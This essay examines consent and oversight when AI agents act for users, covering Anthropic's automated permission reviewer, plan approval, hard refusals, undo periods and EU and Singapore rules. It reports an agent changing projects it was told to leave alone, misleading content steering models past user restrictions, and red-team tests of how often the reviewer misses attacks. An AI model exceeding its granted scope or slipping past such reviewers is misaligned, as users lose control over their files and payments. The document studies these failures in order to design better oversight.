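Anthropic describes automated review, now the default on many Claude Code plans, as a mode in which Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf". There is a good argument that this improves consent as well as safety. A client who appoints a broker and limits what he may trade makes more of a decision than one who signs 200 trading slips a day without reading them. Likewise, a user can consider once, without a deadline, who should review her agent's actions. A vendor can explain on one page what the reviewer blocks and how often it fails, but nobody can explain 200 prompts a day. A user who knew how much better the reviewer did than the human testers in Anthropic's test would have a strong reason to choose it.

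Automated review also leaves a more accurate record, because the log shows that a model allowed the payment and later readers won't assume a person considered it. This could matter under a clause that makes the customer responsible for "every approved action". The customer can argue that the clause doesn't clearly cover approval by a model, and courts often read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them.

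The main objection is that this argument depends on the user making a choice, and a default takes effect without one. According to Anthropic, users who had never set a default would get a notice in the product and then start in the new mode. Those who had set a different default might be asked once whether to switch. A user who ignores the notice has decided about as much as the JustAnswer customers who left a pre-ticked box alone. But Anthropic chose the old default too, and few users are likely to have thought carefully about it either.

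But the old default at least showed the user each action. Automated review doesn't ask her about the actions it allows, so she may learn about a decision only from its results. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of practitioners wanted lasting records or audit logs of what their agents had done. A log would help a user discover a mistake only after the agent had made it.

People may also dislike having a model decide for them. When the system in *Options, Not Clicks*, which is built on participants' own choices, disagreed with a model that made consent decisions, all 16 participants sided with the system. The study was small and measured preference, and Yan's results show that people can be comfortable with a design that protects them less. Still, preferences matter if the question is whether someone consented. A person may reasonably want to make her own mistakes with her own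 files, though she has a weaker claim to make them with her employer's database.

Current evidence supports automated review more strongly as a safety measure than as a form of consent. Anthropic could strengthen the case for consent with fairly little effort by asking every user the one-time question and showing the reviewer's miss rate on the same screen. The evidence for that miss rate could also be more independent. Apollo Research, a safety company that worked with Anthropic, tested the reviewer on attacks designed to find its failures. The share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Simon Willison also wants more confirmation from outsiders, and he plans to work on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would make any reviewer's mistakes less harmful.

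Automated review doesn't remove the need for good prompts. In Yan's study, the model flagged all seven overreach actions, and people then approved nearly half of them. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Something may well have gone wrong by then, so this is when prompts most need to explain what the agent is trying to do and why the reviewer objected. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

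### Approving a plan

When an agent presents a plan instead of a single command, the user can see how the steps fit together and object to the whole approach before the agent has done anything. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests letting people edit a plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Edits are better evidence of what the user wanted than approval or rejection alone. If she deletes a step that would have emailed customers, the agent has no authority to email them.

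Plans are weak because the agent writes them before it has seen most of the facts. A plan to "pay all matching invoices" is reasonable until an account number changes. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others too. A plan naming that project would have made the overreach easy to prove, but would have prevented it only if the software enforced the plan.

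An agent could also ask for approval again partway through a task. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to approving everything at the end. An early mistake can spoil all the later work, so a check in the middle may save time overall. The bookkeeper's agent could check in after matching the invoices to the supplier records and before paying anyone. It could present the payments that matched and list the changed account separately.

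### Refusals that a click can't override

Some systems don't let the user approve certain actions. Anthropic's automated review is designed never to let an agent send a company's code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks, though she can still do it herself without the reviewer. Organizations can add their own prohibitions. While in use, the reviewer also suspends very broad standing permissions, such as permission to run any Python command.

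Singapore's framework includes similar examples from companies. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* describes one in which the agent may not act at all when an action is severe and hard to reverse, such as changing who has access to a system. In another, the human resources director of Terminal 3, a data company, authorizes a payroll agent before each monthly run. The authorization caps the total transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything above the cap. A cap alone wouldn't have helped the bookkeeper, because the batch had the right amount but the wrong account.

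These refusals are often compatible with respecting the user's choices, because the decision isn't hers to make. An employer that forbids payments to unverified accounts is limiting what its bookkeeper can authorize, as any principal may. A refusal can also protect people outside the business, who have no other way to object. The case for overriding a user is weakest when only her own property is at risk. Then it is usually enough to make her take the action herself, which gives her time to notice what it involves.

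Firm refusals also block some useful work. Hossain and colleagues ran two small language models through tasks in which misleading content could steer them into breaking the user's restrictions. Blocking every action that their software flagged or couldn't assess cut the runs with unauthorized effects from 110 to 13 out of 240. In a matching set of 240 harmless runs, the agents completed 206 tasks instead of 214. That seems a good trade, but it depended on complete records of the agents' actions. With incomplete records, the agents finished only 76.7% of the harmless tasks, because the software blocked whatever it couldn't assess.

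### Undo and waiting periods

A mistaken approval matters much less if the user can undo the action. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether an action can be undone and how. A user can reasonably answer "Delete 14 files? You can restore them for 30 days" without much thought, because much less is at stake than with "Delete 14 files permanently?"

For reversible actions, Yan proposes replacing the approval prompt with a short countdown. The agent goes ahead unless the user cancels, and she can still undo the action afterwards. This saves many clicks, but it treats her silence as permission. Under the Restatement of Agency, silence counts as consent only if a reasonable person would have spoken up, and a user who has gone to lunch has no reason to speak. A countdown is therefore acceptable for moving an email to a folder, which she can easily undo, but not for sending one.

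When an action is hard to reverse, the default should be to do nothing if the user doesn't answer. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when the human supervisors can't be reached. A vendor could also delay the action after the user approves it. If the first payment to a changed account had been held until the next morning, the bookkeeper's office would have had time to phone the supplier, though one invoice would have been paid a day late. The delay would help only if someone knew the reason for it.

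*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring authentication, such as a password, before very sensitive actions. This shows who approved the action and interrupts the habit of clicking, but the bookkeeper would have learned no more by typing a password under "Run payment batch?" than by clicking. The same paper explains why undo has limits. After a user withdraws her consent, another agent may keep acting on it, and other companies may already have stored her data.

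### What official guidance asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight of AI, applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so it doesn't cover permission prompts in general. High-risk systems include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Article 14 would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that pays a company's suppliers.

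The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a system with excellent monitoring and a stop button might comply without any approval prompts. Hundreds of unreadable prompts might not be enough to make a system comply.

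*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law gives too little weight to design and context as causes of automation bias. The experiments support that criticism. Showing the bookkeeper the changed account number would have helped her much more than telling her that people tend to click too quickly.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Payments often require a second approver too, but this safeguard works only if both people actually check. If each person misses 86% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes are independent, the two together still miss about three-quarters.

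None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026 to high-risk systems that aren't part of another product, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed this to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Singapore's framework deals with agents much more directly, but it is guidance, not law. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's January announcement, describes it as recommendations for organizations. The May version advises them to require human approval for unusual behavior and for high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments, permanent deletion and sending messages. It recommends short, clear approval requests that explain the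 risk, instead of long logs. For high-risk actions, the person may also have to write down a reason before approving or rejecting.

This fits the experimental evidence fairly well, as long as "short" doesn't mean leaving out what matters. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the shortest prompts produced the most unsafe approvals, and the full log took the longest to read. Tencent's coding agent, one of the framework's case studies, offers a reasonable compromise by explaining complicated commands and their side effects in plain language. For example, it tells the user that a command will back up a database without changing the original.

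IMDA also advises organizations to check whether their reviewers are paying attention, and treats low refusal rates and very short response times as possible signs of rubber-stamping. The refusal rate is a weak sign when most requests are harmless. Response times are more useful, at least at the extremes, because someone who approves a $60,000 payment batch in one second hasn't read it.

Singapore's guidance would require human approval for the bookkeeper's payment, and she gave it. But "Run payment batch?" doesn't make the risk clear, and the changed account was the kind of unusual event that should have led to a separate check. The framework also advises organizations to settle in their contracts who is responsible for what, and to reconsider using an agent if that leaves them with more risk than they can accept. Her employer could have asked what its staff would see before approving an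 action, and it had good reason to, because a clause made it responsible for every approved action.
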